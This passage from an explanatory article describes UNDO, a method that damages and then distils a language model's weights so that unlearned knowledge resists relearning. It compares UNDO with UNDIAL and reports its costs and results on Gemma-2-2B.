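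Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random weights

The mixing value α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. A higher α makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as many training steps. That comparison leaves out the extra computation needed to run the teacher at each step. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

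Among these studies, this is the only relearning comparison that explicitly includes a method trained on an edited version of the model's own predictions. The researchers ran that method, UNDIAL, on both the language and arithmetic tasks. After 40 and 500 steps of retraining, UNDO combined forgetting and retained ability better than any other unlearning method, including UNDIAL. They present those results as graphs, without separate figures for UNDIAL. The comparison fits their explanation, since UNDIAL also distils a model into itself but leaves the old weights undamaged. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of damaging the weights, because UNDO's target came from MaxEnt.

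Results on a larger model were less impressive. With Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, UNDO made two unlearning methods harder to reverse. But it also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. At α = 0.25 the general-knowledge score fell from 55% to 49%, and at α = 0.6 it fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

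The researchers blame too little repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. In the small test cases, repair at α = 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the original training data. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could train on that much data, but most other groups could not.

Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could unlearn the knowledge first with little extra computation. Training on an edited self-target could produce the suppressed teacher for this, although Lee, Foote and colleagues did not try it. The formula for the target would still matter, because a new student learns whatever can be inferred from the teacher's predictions. If deleting Lyon leaves a teacher that assigns high probability to other French cities, the student will learn that the scientist was probably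 French.
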